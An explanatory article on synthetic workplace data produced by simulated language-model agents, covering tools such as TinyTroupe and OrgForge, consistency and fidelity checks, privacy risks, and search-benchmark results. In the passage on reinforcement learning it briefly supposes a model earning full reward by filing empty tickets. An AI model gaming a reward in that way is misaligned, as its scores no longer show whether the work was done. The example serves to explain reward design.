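# Synthetic data from simulated agents: software testing, model training and quality risks

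## How simulated agents produce data

Synthetic data is data that a computer program generates, rather than data recorded from real life. One way to make it is to set up language models as fictional people, give each of them a job and a situation, and collect the text they produce as they chat, send emails and file documents. Researchers and software companies use this text to test products that read workplace documents or talk to customers, and to train other language models. Real mailboxes and chat logs are private and contain few of the rare cases that testers want to see.

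A *simulated agent* is a language model that has a role, a memory and a setting, and acts or writes in that role. Its *persona* is the written description of the person it plays (age, job, beliefs, habits).

### Basic terms

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces a passage of any length. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on an enormous body of text.

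Prompting steers the finished model with text, such as instructions, examples or a character description, without changing its weights. In fine-tuning, a developer collects inputs paired with desired outputs and adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. If one model wrote the examples and another learns from them, the first is called the teacher and the second the student. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt without an example to copy, a program or a judge gives the result a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

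A model on its own only produces text. It affects other software through tool calls, which are short outputs in a fixed format that name a function, such as a search of an order database, and its inputs. The surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and puts the best-matching passages into the prompt, and the model answers from them. The full record of one interaction, including its messages, tool calls and tool results, is called a *trajectory*.

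### How TinyTroupe works

TinyTroupe, an open-source Python library from Microsoft, is a good example of how simulated agents produce data. It grew out of an internal hackathon, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *TinyTroupe* (Salem, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes the library's design.

A simulation starts with personas, which the library's developers want "long and as detailed as possible". They want this detail for control, because the model fills in whatever the description leaves out and the experimenter cannot see how. Their sample persona, a 30-year-old German architect called Oscar, has an education, long-term goals, a job description, a manner of speaking and ratings on five standard personality traits. Personas like this are tedious to write by hand, so the library can generate them. The experimenter describes a population in ordinary language, and the model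 works out which characteristics vary among its members, plans how many people should have each combination and writes a persona for each person.

A simulated agent receives *stimuli* and returns *actions*. A stimulus may be a remark from someone else or a thought the experimenter plants. The library assembles a prompt from general instructions, the persona and the agent's current state, and the model answers with actions such as THINK or TALK, until DONE ends the turn. The agent has two memory stores, one for events in order and one for facts without dates. Tools add further actions, such as the simulated word processor's WRITE_DOCUMENT, which creates a file on disk.

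Agents interact in a shared environment that tracks time and passes what one agent says with a TALK action to another as a stimulus, so the experimenter doesn't have to relay messages. The experimenter can also have the model write what happens next. In a simulated consulting office, Salem and colleagues repeatedly asked for a new customer whose problems differed from the previous customer's, and obtained reports on consumer products, sustainable energy, agricultural supply chains and shipping. The first documents had only a paragraph or two per section, so the developers added a step that expands them.

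The last step is to extract data from the simulation. An exporter saves a document as a Word or PDF file without altering its content. A reducer applies fixed rules, for example to turn the TALK actions into a chat dataset. An extractor uses a language model to read the whole simulation and fill in whatever format the experimenter requests, which is more flexible, but the model may misread the simulation.

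### A late delivery, step by step

Take an invented bicycle maker. Before anything runs, the experimenter writes down a few facts outside the simulation: order 1182, for 400 brake sets, was due on Monday 3 March and will arrive on Thursday 6 March. This record is the *ground truth*, against which anyone can later check documents and answers. There are two personas. Marta, 44, buys parts and writes curt messages; Tomasz, 29, runs the loading dock and explains everything at length. The experimenter has also built a mail tool for her and a ticket board for him. (Salem and colleagues mention an issue board only as something a user could add.)

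On Monday morning Tomasz's stimulus is an empty dock and a carrier's notice with the new date. The model, prompted with his persona, returns a THINK action about the assembly line running short, a TALK action that tells Marta about the delay, and DONE. The environment delivers the message. Marta's prompt now includes it, and the model returns a TALK action asking how many sets are left. In the next step the answer is sixty. Marta's mail tool then produces an email asking the supplier to send part of the order early, and Tomasz's board produces a ticket with the order number and the new date.

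The run leaves a short chat thread, an email and a ticket, plus a log of private thoughts that no real office would have on file. An extractor could condense all of it into one line:

`{"order": 1182, "due": "3 March", "expected": "6 March", "in_stock": 60}`

Three of those values come from the experimenter's record, but the model made up the stock figure of sixty mid-conversation. If the email to the supplier puts the stock at eighty, nothing in the ground truth would expose the contradiction.

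### Proposed uses and a stated limit

Microsoft's README for *TinyTroupe* proposes testing "search engines, chatbots or copilots" by giving them the simulated agents' output and evaluating their responses. It also proposes using the output as realistic data for training models, and suggests simulated focus groups and advertising trials. The project page warns that outputs may be unrealistic or factually wrong, and makes users responsible for checking them.

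Salem and colleagues argue that a simulation can be only as realistic as its underlying model allows, and that model biases often make agents behave differently from real people. They call the simulations "approximations of reality". Part of the problem is that developers train most models to be accurate, polite and thorough assistants, while a simulated population needs to include people who are wrong, rude or bored.

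As a partial remedy, the library can score each proposed action against the persona, discard a poor one and ask the model again with an explanation of the fault. In a simulated market study, this check caught an agent that was about to say yes to an adults-only holiday service although its persona had children.

Salem and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had a language model score the results from 0 to 9. In debates on controversial themes, correction raised adherence to the persona from 6.16 to 6.63 and consistency with the agent's own earlier behaviour from 5.81 to 6.79. In brainstorming sessions with "difficult customers", the researchers combined correction with a nudge towards new ideas. Adherence rose from 4.15 to 4.95, but self-consistency fell from 5.60 to 3.54 and fluency from 6.34 to 3.22. In a separate run, the nudge alone barely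 changed fluency, so correction is the more likely cause of the drop in fluency. Forcing a model back into character can apparently make the text worse in other ways, at least with a model this small.

### Other kinds of test and training data

Software testers have long used rule-generated data, which a program makes by filling templates or drawing values at random. *OfficeBench* (2024), a set of office tasks for testing AI agents, combines such data with model-written text. To make up exam results for a class, it used ChatGPT to list student names and a short program to draw each score between 0 and 100. The scores are exact and easy to check. A rule-based generator could also produce ten thousand late orders for the bicycle maker, but it could not write a conversation in which Marta loses patience.

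Unlike synthetic data, anonymised data starts as text written by real people, with names and other identifying details removed. It therefore keeps their habits and the true frequency of events. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) reviews the difficulties in medicine, where removing identities is costly and imperfect, expert labelling is slow, and rare diseases stay rare in the data. Generated conversations have no real patient behind them and can include as many rare cases as their makers want, but there is no guarantee that anyone ever talked that way.

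Single-prompt generation is the method most similar to simulation, and the finished texts can look alike. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a study of artificial counselling sessions, used both methods. In the single-prompt method, one call to a model returned the entire conversation, including timestamps. In the simulation, a patient agent and a counsellor agent took turns until a detector found signs of a farewell or the conversation reached 150 turns.

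A single model writing both sides of a conversation knows both characters' secrets, while separate agents know only their own. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared the two methods on 90 social scenarios, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Characters reached their goals significantly more often when one model scripted both sides. In bargaining over a second-hand purchase, the scripted characters always struck a deal, whereas separate agents tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely. A scripted simulation of a negotiation with a supplier would therefore be misleading, even if it read well.

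Zhou and colleagues' human raters found the scripts substantially more natural than the agents' wordy exchanges. De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025), in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, reached the opposite result with newer models. They generated job interviews from 100 career summaries, using either a single prompt or two agents, and asked a judge model which of two interviews was less likely to be AI-written. With Llama 3.3 as both writer and judge, two-agent interviews won 81% of their comparisons and single-prompt interviews won 8%. With GPT-4o in both roles, the figures were 49% and 18%. The two-agent method used about six times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill), because the model must reread the conversation at each new turn.

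These results do not settle which method sounds more human. De Baer and colleagues used models as judges, and they cite earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators only about 66% of the time. In *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints* (2025), two people rated 96 group conversations, and neither method scored better on every measure. A stronger reason to use separate agents is that each can lack information that the others have, as colleagues and customers do.

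### Where the method came from

Researchers had models write their own training material before anyone gave the models characters to play. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 handwritten tasks. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, asked for new ones, removed near-duplicates and added the rest to the pool, until they had about 52,000 instructions. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these.

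The next year, in *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues had two models talk to each other, one as a user giving instructions and the other as an assistant carrying them out. They paired each of 50 user roles with each of 50 assistant roles and gave every pair ten tasks, producing 25,000 conversations that they used for fine-tuning. The agents sometimes swapped roles, and some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye, so the researchers added stopping rules and a limit of 40 messages.

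*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) gave simulated agents a memory. Designers of game characters had mostly written behaviour rules by hand, which cannot cover an open world, while reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in contests with a clear score. The paper instead placed 25 language-model agents in a small simulated town. Each agent kept a written log of its experiences, retrieved entries by relevance, recency and importance, drew broader conclusions from them and made daily plans. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and invitations spread through the town and guests turned up on time. The agents also inherited an overly formal way of speaking from the model. Park and colleagues add that describing agents as "doing" things is shorthand and does not imply genuine agency. TinyTroupe builds directly on this work.

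*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses personas to make synthetic data more varied. Repeating one prompt yields much the same item each time, and random sampling adds little variety. Changing the persona in the prompt changes the result. For example, a request for a maths problem produces one about fuel for a removal driver and one about reaction rates for a chemist. The team had a model infer from web pages who might read or write them, then asked it who was close to those people, which added children and others who leave few traces online. After removing near-duplicates, they had just over a billion personas, each a sentence or two long. Different personas can still produce nearly the same behaviour, a failure known as persona collapse, so a billion personas may not produce a billion distinct behaviours.

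Researchers also use simulated agents to produce office data. *Using Large Language Models to Generate Authentic Multi-agent Knowledge Work Datasets* (2024) introduced a generator that assigns tasks to simulated office workers and keeps the resulting documents and emails. *SentinelBench* (2026), a test for agents that monitor applications over long periods, uses 100 personas across ten simulated applications, including a mail client with 260 emails. Simulations have also become much longer. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) ran 1,000 artificial work computers through a month of simulated work each. An average run took 2,272 turns and 8.59 hours, involved between five and six simulated collaborators, and increased the number of files on the computer from about 112 to 197. Sets of personas have grown too. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion personas,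 with up to 1,290 attributes, for use in surveys, chatbots, websites and apps.

### What tests and training each require

*SDialog* (2025) presents a toolkit for generating conversations to evaluate conversational systems and create training datasets. The same conversation can serve either purpose, but it must meet different standards for each.

A test needs a known right answer. Suppose a tester loads the bicycle maker's files into a search assistant and asks when the brake sets will arrive. The tester knows the answer is 6 March because the date was in the record before the simulation began. If the model had mistakenly written 7 March in the ticket, an assistant that reported the ticket accurately would be marked wrong, and the tester might look for a fault in the assistant when the error came from the model. Apartsin and Aperstein describe a similar practice in medicine, where a developer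 can first choose a label, such as the urgency of a case, and then have the model write a message to match. Labelling the text afterwards risks the labeller misreading it.

Fine-tuning can tolerate more error than testing. When Wang and colleagues checked 200 of their generated examples, only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. Training on the generated data still raised GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference answers. Many of the faulty examples were partly right or at least in the right format, and the original model could barely follow instructions. The same data would have been useless as an answer key, because a perfect system would have failed about two questions in five.

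Fine-tuning needs examples worth imitating. A wrong stock figure in Marta's email may do a student model little harm, but if every simulated buyer writes like a courteous assistant, the student will learn to write that way too. Reinforcement learning depends instead on the reward. If a program gives full marks whenever a ticket exists, a model can earn them by filing empty tickets, but the model has to get the date right if the program compares it with the ground truth.

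## Keeping facts consistent across simulated documents

*Consistency* means that documents agree with each other, and *factual fidelity* means that they agree with the ground truth. Suppose Marta's email and Tomasz's ticket both mention when order 1182 will arrive. If the email gives 6 March and the ticket gives 7 March, they are inconsistent and at least one is wrong. If both give 7 March but the experimenter's record gives 6 March, they are consistent but both wrong.

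Fidelity is stronger than consistency because documents that match the record cannot contradict each other on anything it covers, while consistent documents can easily share a mistake. For facts outside the record, such as the sixty brake sets the model made up, a tester can check only consistency.

Either check has to allow for time. A delivery schedule from the previous week that still lists 3 March is out of date rather than false. Real company files contain many such outdated documents, and simulations can include them on purpose. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues at Google (2026) generated seven sets of fictional company data. For 64% of their test questions, the files still contained an outdated version of a fact needed for the answer.

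A single fact can also affect many documents. In *PhantomWiki*, Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) give the example that changing Mozart's date of birth to 2025 would also require editing Beethoven's article, in case it mentions a meeting in 1787. The team generated fictional people with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, and tried having Llama 3.3 write an article about each from the known facts. The articles contained errors, so the team used fixed templates instead. These keep the facts correct, but they produce sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer," which don't read like real office correspondence.

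### How OrgForge works

*OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) describes a simulated software company in which a language model writes the prose but an ordinary program, the engine, controls the facts. The engine is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. It stores the company's state, including who is on call, who owns which ticket, which deals are open, and how healthy the computer systems are on a scale from 0 to 100. Each simulated day runs as follows.

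1. Language models act as planners for the departments. They receive the current state and the history, and propose events for the day in a structured format. Engineering plans first, and sales, HR and the others get its plan as input.
2. A validator, which is also ordinary code, accepts or rejects each proposal. It checks that everyone involved exists, that enough time has passed since the last similar event, and that the event fits the state. For example, it blocks a celebration when system health is below 40. An event of an unfamiliar type passes only if it would produce a familiar kind of document.
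3. The engine carries out the accepted events and adds each one to the *event log*, with the time, the people involved, the linked documents and the facts. Nothing can alter an entry afterwards, and the log serves as the ground truth.
4. A language model writes the documents. Its prompt contains the facts that the document needs, such as a ticket's number, title and status, so the model is left to choose the wording.

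In this design, the bicycle maker's log might contain an entry like this:

`{"time": "3 March 08:05", "type": "delivery_delayed", "actors": ["Tomasz"], "facts": {"order": 1182, "expected": "6 March", "in_stock": 60}}`

The stock figure now comes from the engine, so anyone can check Marta's email to the supplier against it. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test for software that detects insider threats, the same engine writes the answers to a separate file that the detector never reads.

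Facts and prose are not completely separate. A model that reviews a colleague's code writes a comment and sets a field to "approved" or "changes requested", and the engine acts only on the field. If the comment praises the code but the field is set to "changes requested", the log stays orderly but the comment misleads its readers. A sentiment scorer also reads the Slack messages and moves employees' stress up or down by as much as five points, although Flynt states that no change of state depends on prose.

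In a 60-day run with 41 employees, OrgForge produced 4,788 documents, messages and other records, along with 16,792 log entries. According to Flynt, a second run from the same settings and random seed would have the same departures, breakdowns and customer emails, but different wording and partly different meetings. Test questions should therefore depend only on the repeatable entries.

### Clocks and missing emails

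A language model that makes up timestamps can easily date a reply before the message it answers. OrgForge prevents this by giving each employee a separate clock. When an employee works alone, only their clock moves forward. When employees interact, the engine first sets their clocks to the latest time among them, then moves them all forward.

Suppose Tomasz's clock is at 9:10 and Marta's is at 9:40 when she asks him how many brake sets are left. If the engine used only his clock, his answer could go out at 9:15, 25 minutes before her question. Moving his clock to 9:40 before he replies puts the answer after the question.

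The log also makes it possible to check that something did not happen. In most generated collections, a missing email is not evidence of this, because the model may simply not have written one. OrgForge sends a customer email only when the conditions of a rule are met. Customers complain when a component they use breaks down, and they send a question when a negotiation has stalled for more than three days or a contract is up for renewal within 60 days. A few other conditions also trigger emails, and some of those involve chance.

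If Redis, a data store, fails and a customer who uses only Kafka and PostgreSQL does not write in, a tester can check that there was no complaint from this customer. A search assistant that reports one has made it up. The engine also drops about 15% of emails and logs each one with a note that nobody took action.

### Tracing a $200 credit

Flynt works through an example that starts with a question: why does the invoice for a customer called Acme Corp include a $200 credit?

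In the log, a Redis cluster fails on day 8 at 09:15 and system health drops from 85 to 42. Three minutes later, the engine matches the fault to the list of components that Acme depends on and raises Acme's support ticket to urgent. At 09:20 it flags Acme's contract renewal as at risk, and at 11:42 Acme's contact sends a complaint. The breakdown ends on day 10 at 23:32, after 62.3 hours.

Acme pays $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month. Its contract grants a credit of 2% of monthly revenue for each breach day, and the first calendar day of a breakdown does not count. This one touched three calendar days, which leaves two breach days:

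$5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = $200

Every entry has the same incident number, so a program can follow the chain back from the invoice without reading any prose. A search assistant has only the documents, so it has to find and combine them. The amount appears only in the invoice, the cause appears only in the engineers' report on the breakdown, and the complaint shows only that the breakdown affected the customer.

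Flynt dates the engineers' report to day 9, although the breakdown ends on day 10 and companies normally write such reports afterwards. This may just be a slip in the example. But synchronised clocks would not prevent it unless the engine also required the repair to be finished before the report was written.

### Consistent hallucination

Flynt compared OrgForge with two simpler methods on ten incidents. In both of these methods, a model wrote five documents from a written brief about an incident. In independent generation, the model saw only the brief each time, while in chained generation it also saw the documents it had already written.

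Entity agreement measures whether the documents mention the same people, tickets and technical components. The fidelity score combines how many of the recorded names appear in the text (35%), whether the text implies the recorded facts according to a second model (45%), and whether the numbers match (20%).

| | OrgForge | Chained | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity agreement | 0.992 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
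| Factual fidelity | 0.996 | 0.540 | 0.532 |

Chaining made the documents agree much more often but had no detectable effect on fidelity. The 95% confidence intervals for the two fidelity scores, 0.477 to 0.602 and 0.459 to 0.604, are nearly the same. Flynt attributes this to *consistent hallucination*, in which the model makes up a detail in an early document, such as the cause of a breakdown, and repeats it in later documents because their prompts include it. Searching for contradictions will not reveal the made-up detail, because the documents agree on it.

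The comparison covers only ten incidents, and the person who built OrgForge also designed it. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain a fidelity gap of 0.46. A more serious problem is that the measure of agreement differs between methods. For chained and independent generation, it is the number of names two documents share, divided by the number that appear in either. For OrgForge, the notes to the results define it as the share of names in the documents that also appear in the log, although the main text describes pairwise comparisons for OrgForge too.

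The two definitions can give very different scores. If a ticket names Marta and Tomasz, and an email names Marta, Tomasz and the supplier, the overlap is two thirds, but the score under OrgForge's definition is 1 if all three names are in the log. The 0.992 is therefore not comparable with the 0.850. The rise from 0.647 to 0.850 is sound because Flynt measured both the same way.

The fidelity scores also need careful interpretation, partly because Flynt scored OrgForge's documents against the log and the others against the brief. A document loses points for leaving facts out as well as for getting them wrong, so a score of 0.54 does not mean nearly half the statements were false. If the chained documents had all repeated the same incomplete selection of true facts, they would also have scored high on agreement and low on fidelity. Flynt infers from the averages that the chained documents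 repeated inventions, but measuring how common this was would require tracing individual false statements from one document to the next.

OrgForge's own score of 0.996 is probably too high. The number check allows a 15% error, so a credit of $225 would pass as $200. Flynt's breakdown by document type covers tickets, code submissions and wiki pages but omits Slack threads, which make up two thirds of the 60-day run.

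SynthCorp also keeps a log of events and has a model write the documents, but its error rates are higher. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model inspect the steps of the programs that build the data. It flagged 3.6% of the steps in the six smaller datasets, and 7.1% in the largest, as producing the wrong output. In most of these cases a document contradicted the database, for example on a figure or a status code. The reference answers stayed correct because the system computes them from the database and checks them against the log.

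### WinSyn's daily diaries

In *WINSYN*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research India have a language model write the ground truth too. They decided against letting simulated employees pursue their goals freely, because such simulations tend to go off on tangents and it is hard to know the right answers to questions about them.

WinSyn starts instead from a short account of a project, such as a newsletter or a set of release notes, which a model expands in stages. The model invents a staff of 20 to 25 people, divides the project into five to ten large pieces of work, and divides each of those into dated tasks. For every task and working day, it then writes a diary entry recording what each person did, what held them up and who solved the problem. The system draws the test questions and answers from these diaries before it generates the emails, which may add detail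 but must not change any answer.

Programs check the structure at each stage, and models acting as critics send faulty parts back for rewriting. A typical fault is the "future leak", in which the description of a piece of work mentions something that has not happened yet. WinSyn also deliberately adds email threads in which someone makes a false statement and then corrects it. The diaries show which version is right.

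The diaries serve the same purpose as OrgForge's event log, but with weaker guarantees. If two diary entries contradict each other, the ground truth is faulty, and the main protection is that another model might detect the contradiction. All the questions are answerable, so the datasets do not test whether an assistant can recognise that something never happened. Sutradhar and colleagues did not measure how closely the emails resemble real ones.

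In return, nobody has to program the company. Two of the four datasets started from public documents, one from the payments firm Stripe and one from the code editor VS Code. But the method needs much more computation. The datasets contain between 127 and 181 emails each and took between 5,284 and 8,188 model calls, or about 30 to 65 per email. The computation grows roughly with the square of the number of employees and tasks, so large companies require a very large amount of it.

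### The cost of writing the rules

Writing the rules for an engine that runs a simulated company takes expert time. For *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) worked with ten practitioners who had experience with business software for purchasing and manufacturing. About 40 hours of interviews and reviews yielded 29 workflow patterns, from which a program generated 300 test tasks with known best solutions. Once the rules exist, further tasks take almost no extra work. In *CorporateBench*, Hamilton, Sun and colleagues (2026) use such a design to simulate companies with between 12 and 10,210 employees, the largest of which comes with 232,692 documents.

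Rana and Ivanov warn that the rules can be wrong. If OrgForge's programmer had forgotten that the first day of a breakdown does not count, Acme's credit would be $300. The invoice would still match the log, and neither a consistency check nor a fidelity check would reveal the mistake.

SynthCorp uses a model to write some of the rules. The model proposes types of events from a short description of the business, a person approves or edits them, and a compiler turns them into programs made of twelve basic operations. Generating a dataset takes minutes to hours. Errors can get into the rules. Across the seven datasets, the programs violated 12.7% of the required relationships between data values, for instance by drawing two related values independently. In the bicycle maker's records, an order's delivery date could then fall before its order date.

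Only events that the rules allow can happen in such a world. Every incident in OrgForge is a failure of computer infrastructure, and every customer company has a single contact person. Flynt lists missed filing deadlines and regulatory findings as possible additions. Until the rules cover more situations, a search assistant could answer every question about the simulated company correctly without dealing with a regulator or with two people at the same customer who want different things.

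## Testing search and assistant software on simulated documents

A software test needs an input, an expected answer, and a way to compare that answer with what the software returns. In the bicycle maker's case, the input is the question about the brake sets, together with the company's files, and the expected answer is 6 March. A program that checks answers by searching for the text "6 March" would reject "three days late", which is also correct, and accept "not before 6 March", which is not. Testers therefore often ask a language model whether two answers agree, although the model also makes mistakes.

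Companies rarely publish the files that such a test needs, because they are confidential. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) describes the substitutes as poor because software vendors' demonstration accounts hold a handful of records, while hand-built datasets cover one or two systems and go out of date. The best-known real collection is the email of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. A US regulator published the messages after investigating the company. They are about 25 years old, include no chat threads or support tickets, and come from one very unusual firm.

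### Whether simulated records are free of private data

Simulated employees' emails could contain real people's personal information, because the model that writes them learned from text about real people. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) recounts how researchers extracted people's names and addresses from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. A simulated contact list could therefore include a real person's phone number.

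Models seem to reproduce personal details from their training data only rarely when nothing in the prompt points to the person. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave three multilingual models the text that came just before an email address or phone number in their training data. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In most of these cases, the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as the person's name or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Without such cues, the rate fell to almost zero in all 32 languages. The largest model has 13 billion weights, and larger models tend to memorise more, so the result may not hold for current ones.

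The risk is greater if developers train the generator on private records. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) discusses audits in which auditors plant unusual artificial records, or canaries, in a private dataset, then try to tell from the synthetic text which records the generator was trained on. It concludes that synthetic text can leak significant information about the real data used to train the generator. Some developers use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the output. But *SynBench* (2025) points out that this guarantee does not cover private data included in the model's original training.

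Designers can also put personal details into simulated data themselves. Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) used new messages on themes from the Enron collection in *EmailBench*, a set of test tasks for email assistants. They kept names, email addresses and job roles linked to real people, and they warn against treating synthetic data as anonymised. This warning also applies to a company that simulates its own office using its real staff list.

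### How EnterpriseRAG-Bench is built

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test for software that searches company documents. Most of the team works at Onyx, an AI software company. The test has 500 questions about a fictional company, Redwood Inference, and its 511,962 documents from nine kinds of software. Slack threads and emails make up about four fifths of the collection. The rest are engineering and support tickets, sales records, meeting transcripts, code reviews, shared files and wiki pages.

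EnterpriseRAG-Bench starts from a shared plan, which Sun and colleagues call scaffolding, whereas OrgForge simulates events and then documents them. People working with a language model first wrote a company overview, a list of major initiatives, a staff list with reporting lines, a folder structure, and notes on what belongs in each folder. They then divided the initiatives into projects of about 100 documents each. For each project document, the model receives the overview and a list of the project's other documents, and it can open those already written. As a result, the documents refer to the same meetings and decisions.

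This method is too expensive for half a million documents, but giving the model less information causes repetition. When Sun and colleagues generated 100 documents from only the company overview, a judge model flagged over 40% as having a near-duplicate in the set. For the bulk of the collection, they therefore built a topic tree that divides each source into topics and subtopics until no branch holds more than 500 documents. They also give the model the names of the other files in the same branch. According to Sun and colleagues, this stopped the runaway duplication. However, they do not give the model the staff list at this stage, so many of these documents mention employees who are not on the list.

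Because real company files are untidy, the team also added errors. A program moved 5% of the documents to random places within the same source, and a model moved another 3% to plausible but wrong folders. The model also wrote near-copies with changed facts and off-topic files for folders such as `slack/memes`.

The questions fall into ten types. There are 175 basic lookups and 125 "semantic" questions, which avoid the wording of the document that answers them. Others require several documents or a choice between contradictory ones. The collection contains no answer to 20 of the questions. An agent writes each of these by reading several documents on a subject and asking about something just beyond what they cover.

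### Correcting the answer key

For most questions, the answer key lists the documents that a search system should find. But in a collection this large, documents other than the one a model used to write a question may also answer it. If the bicycle maker's key lists only Tomasz's ticket, a system that finds the arrival date in Marta's email would lose marks unfairly.

Sun and colleagues ran three search systems on the questions and combined the documents the systems found with those in the key. Three model judges then classified each document as required, valid (relevant but unnecessary) or invalid. The team added a new document to the key only if a majority classified it as required, and kept an existing one unless a majority classified it as invalid. If the set of required documents changed, a model rewrote the expected answer. Marta's email would probably count as valid, so a system would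 no longer be penalized for finding it.

Before releasing the test, the team discarded the questions that had received corrections and sampled from the rest. The public leaderboard uses a fixed answer key for these questions, and later corrections will go into new versions.

The procedure cannot add a document that all three search systems missed, and three model judges can all make the same mistake. Discarding the corrected questions also favours questions with one clear source, but an employee's question may have several partial answers. Sun and colleagues treat the answer key as a set of hypotheses open to revision.

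### Search results

Sun and colleagues compared three search methods. The first was keyword search with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by how often they contain the question's words, giving more weight to rare words. The second was vector search, which uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The third was an agent that explored the folders for up to ten minutes per question, using command-line tools such as `grep`, which finds text in files. GPT-5.4 both wrote and graded the answers for all three methods.

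| | Keyword search | Vector search | Agent with shell tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Expected facts included in the answer | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| Required documents found | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Irrelevant documents per question | 9.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

Keyword search beat vector search by 44.8% to 32.8% on the semantic questions, although the team had written these to favour vector search. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models are trained mostly on public text, with few internal code names or support tickets. The agent was better at moving from one relevant document to related ones. On questions that require every relevant document, it found 59.0% of those documents, compared with 46.5% for keyword search.

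These baseline results date from May 2026, and newer methods have improved on them. The method in *SAG2* (2026) beats keyword search by 13.00 to 15.54 percentage points on the share of required documents among the top five results.

### Comparison with a real company's documents

To check how realistic the collection is, Sun and colleagues compared it with some of Onyx's own documents and with BrowseComp-Plus, a set of web pages. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction and equals 1 when the directions are identical.

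Sun and colleagues took 1,000 documents from each collection and measured how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours. The average was 0.83 for both the simulated company and Onyx, and 0.69 for the web pages. They then sorted each collection into ten clusters and compared documents from different clusters. The average similarity was 0.50 for the simulated company, 0.36 for Onyx and 0.20 for the web pages, so simulated documents on different subjects resemble each other more than real ones do. The researchers attribute this to models struggling to write realistic off-topic material. They argue that it matters little because search systems easily discard off-topic material.

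The equal local similarity is encouraging because a search system is most likely to confuse near neighbours. But Onyx is only one company, and the simulated company works in the same industry. Sun and colleagues also found, by testing smaller samples, that local similarity rises as a collection grows, so equal values are convincing only for collections of similar size. Most importantly, the comparison covers the documents, not search performance. Running the three search methods on Onyx's files would have tested more directly whether keyword search also performs best on real data.

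### Whether flaws in the documents could change the winner

Sun and colleagues list several flaws in their data. Models repeat familiar patterns where values should be arbitrary, so timestamps cluster on numbers like 123456789 and many companies have names like "ACME". Some documents are in the wrong folders. All documents are flat text, which loses features such as nested email replies and tables in wiki pages. Chat threads are longer than real ones and almost never go off topic, whereas real colleagues misunderstand each other and interrupt with unrelated remarks.

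The odd timestamps are mostly cosmetic, although Sun and colleagues concede that such timestamps could give search systems unintended clues. The tidy conversations may matter more. In a real thread, Tomasz might write only "they're coming Thursday now". A keyword search for "order 1182 brake sets" would miss this message, while vector search might find it from the context. If a simulated Tomasz repeats the order number and the product each time, keyword search gains an advantage it would not have in a real office. The high similarity between different subjects could also hurt vector search, which relies on differences in meaning.

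Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) independently tested part of this in *BM25 Wins at Scale*. They ran several search methods on 28 versions of the EnterpriseRAG-Bench collection, ranging from 1,144 to 511,959 documents, and kept the questions and the documents needed to answer them the same. A correct answer was scored by the share of expected facts it contained, and an incorrect answer scored zero.

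In the smallest collection, an agent exploring the files scored 77.4 and keyword search scored 74.7, a difference that could be due to chance. In the full collection, keyword search scored 50.5, the agent 30.7 and vector search 29.9. The best method can therefore depend on the size of the collection, and a team that tests on a small sample may choose the wrong method.

Wang and colleagues also reworded about 150 questions and ran them on the smallest collection. Keyword search scored 63.9, the agent 73.3 and vector search 51.8. These scores were lower than those for all 500 original questions by about 11 points for keyword search, 4 for the agent and 6 for vector search. The comparison is rough because the sets of questions differ, but it suggests that the original wording favoured keyword search, although vector search still scored lowest after the rewording. The documents were unchanged,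 so the effect of overly focused chat threads remains untested.

In this experiment, combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent a keyword search tool, it scored 69.4 on 150 questions in the full collection, compared with 54.8 for keyword search alone and 36.9 for the agent with only file tools.

### Simulating the business software as well

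A workplace assistant needs connectors, code that fetches data from products such as Slack or Salesforce. To test a connector, developers need something that responds to its requests as the real product would. Gruenbaum and colleagues built Era by Eon for this purpose. A user chooses an industry, a company size, a business model, a set of applications and a random seed. An ordinary program then uses these choices to generate a single record of the company's staff, customers, sales, tickets and calls.

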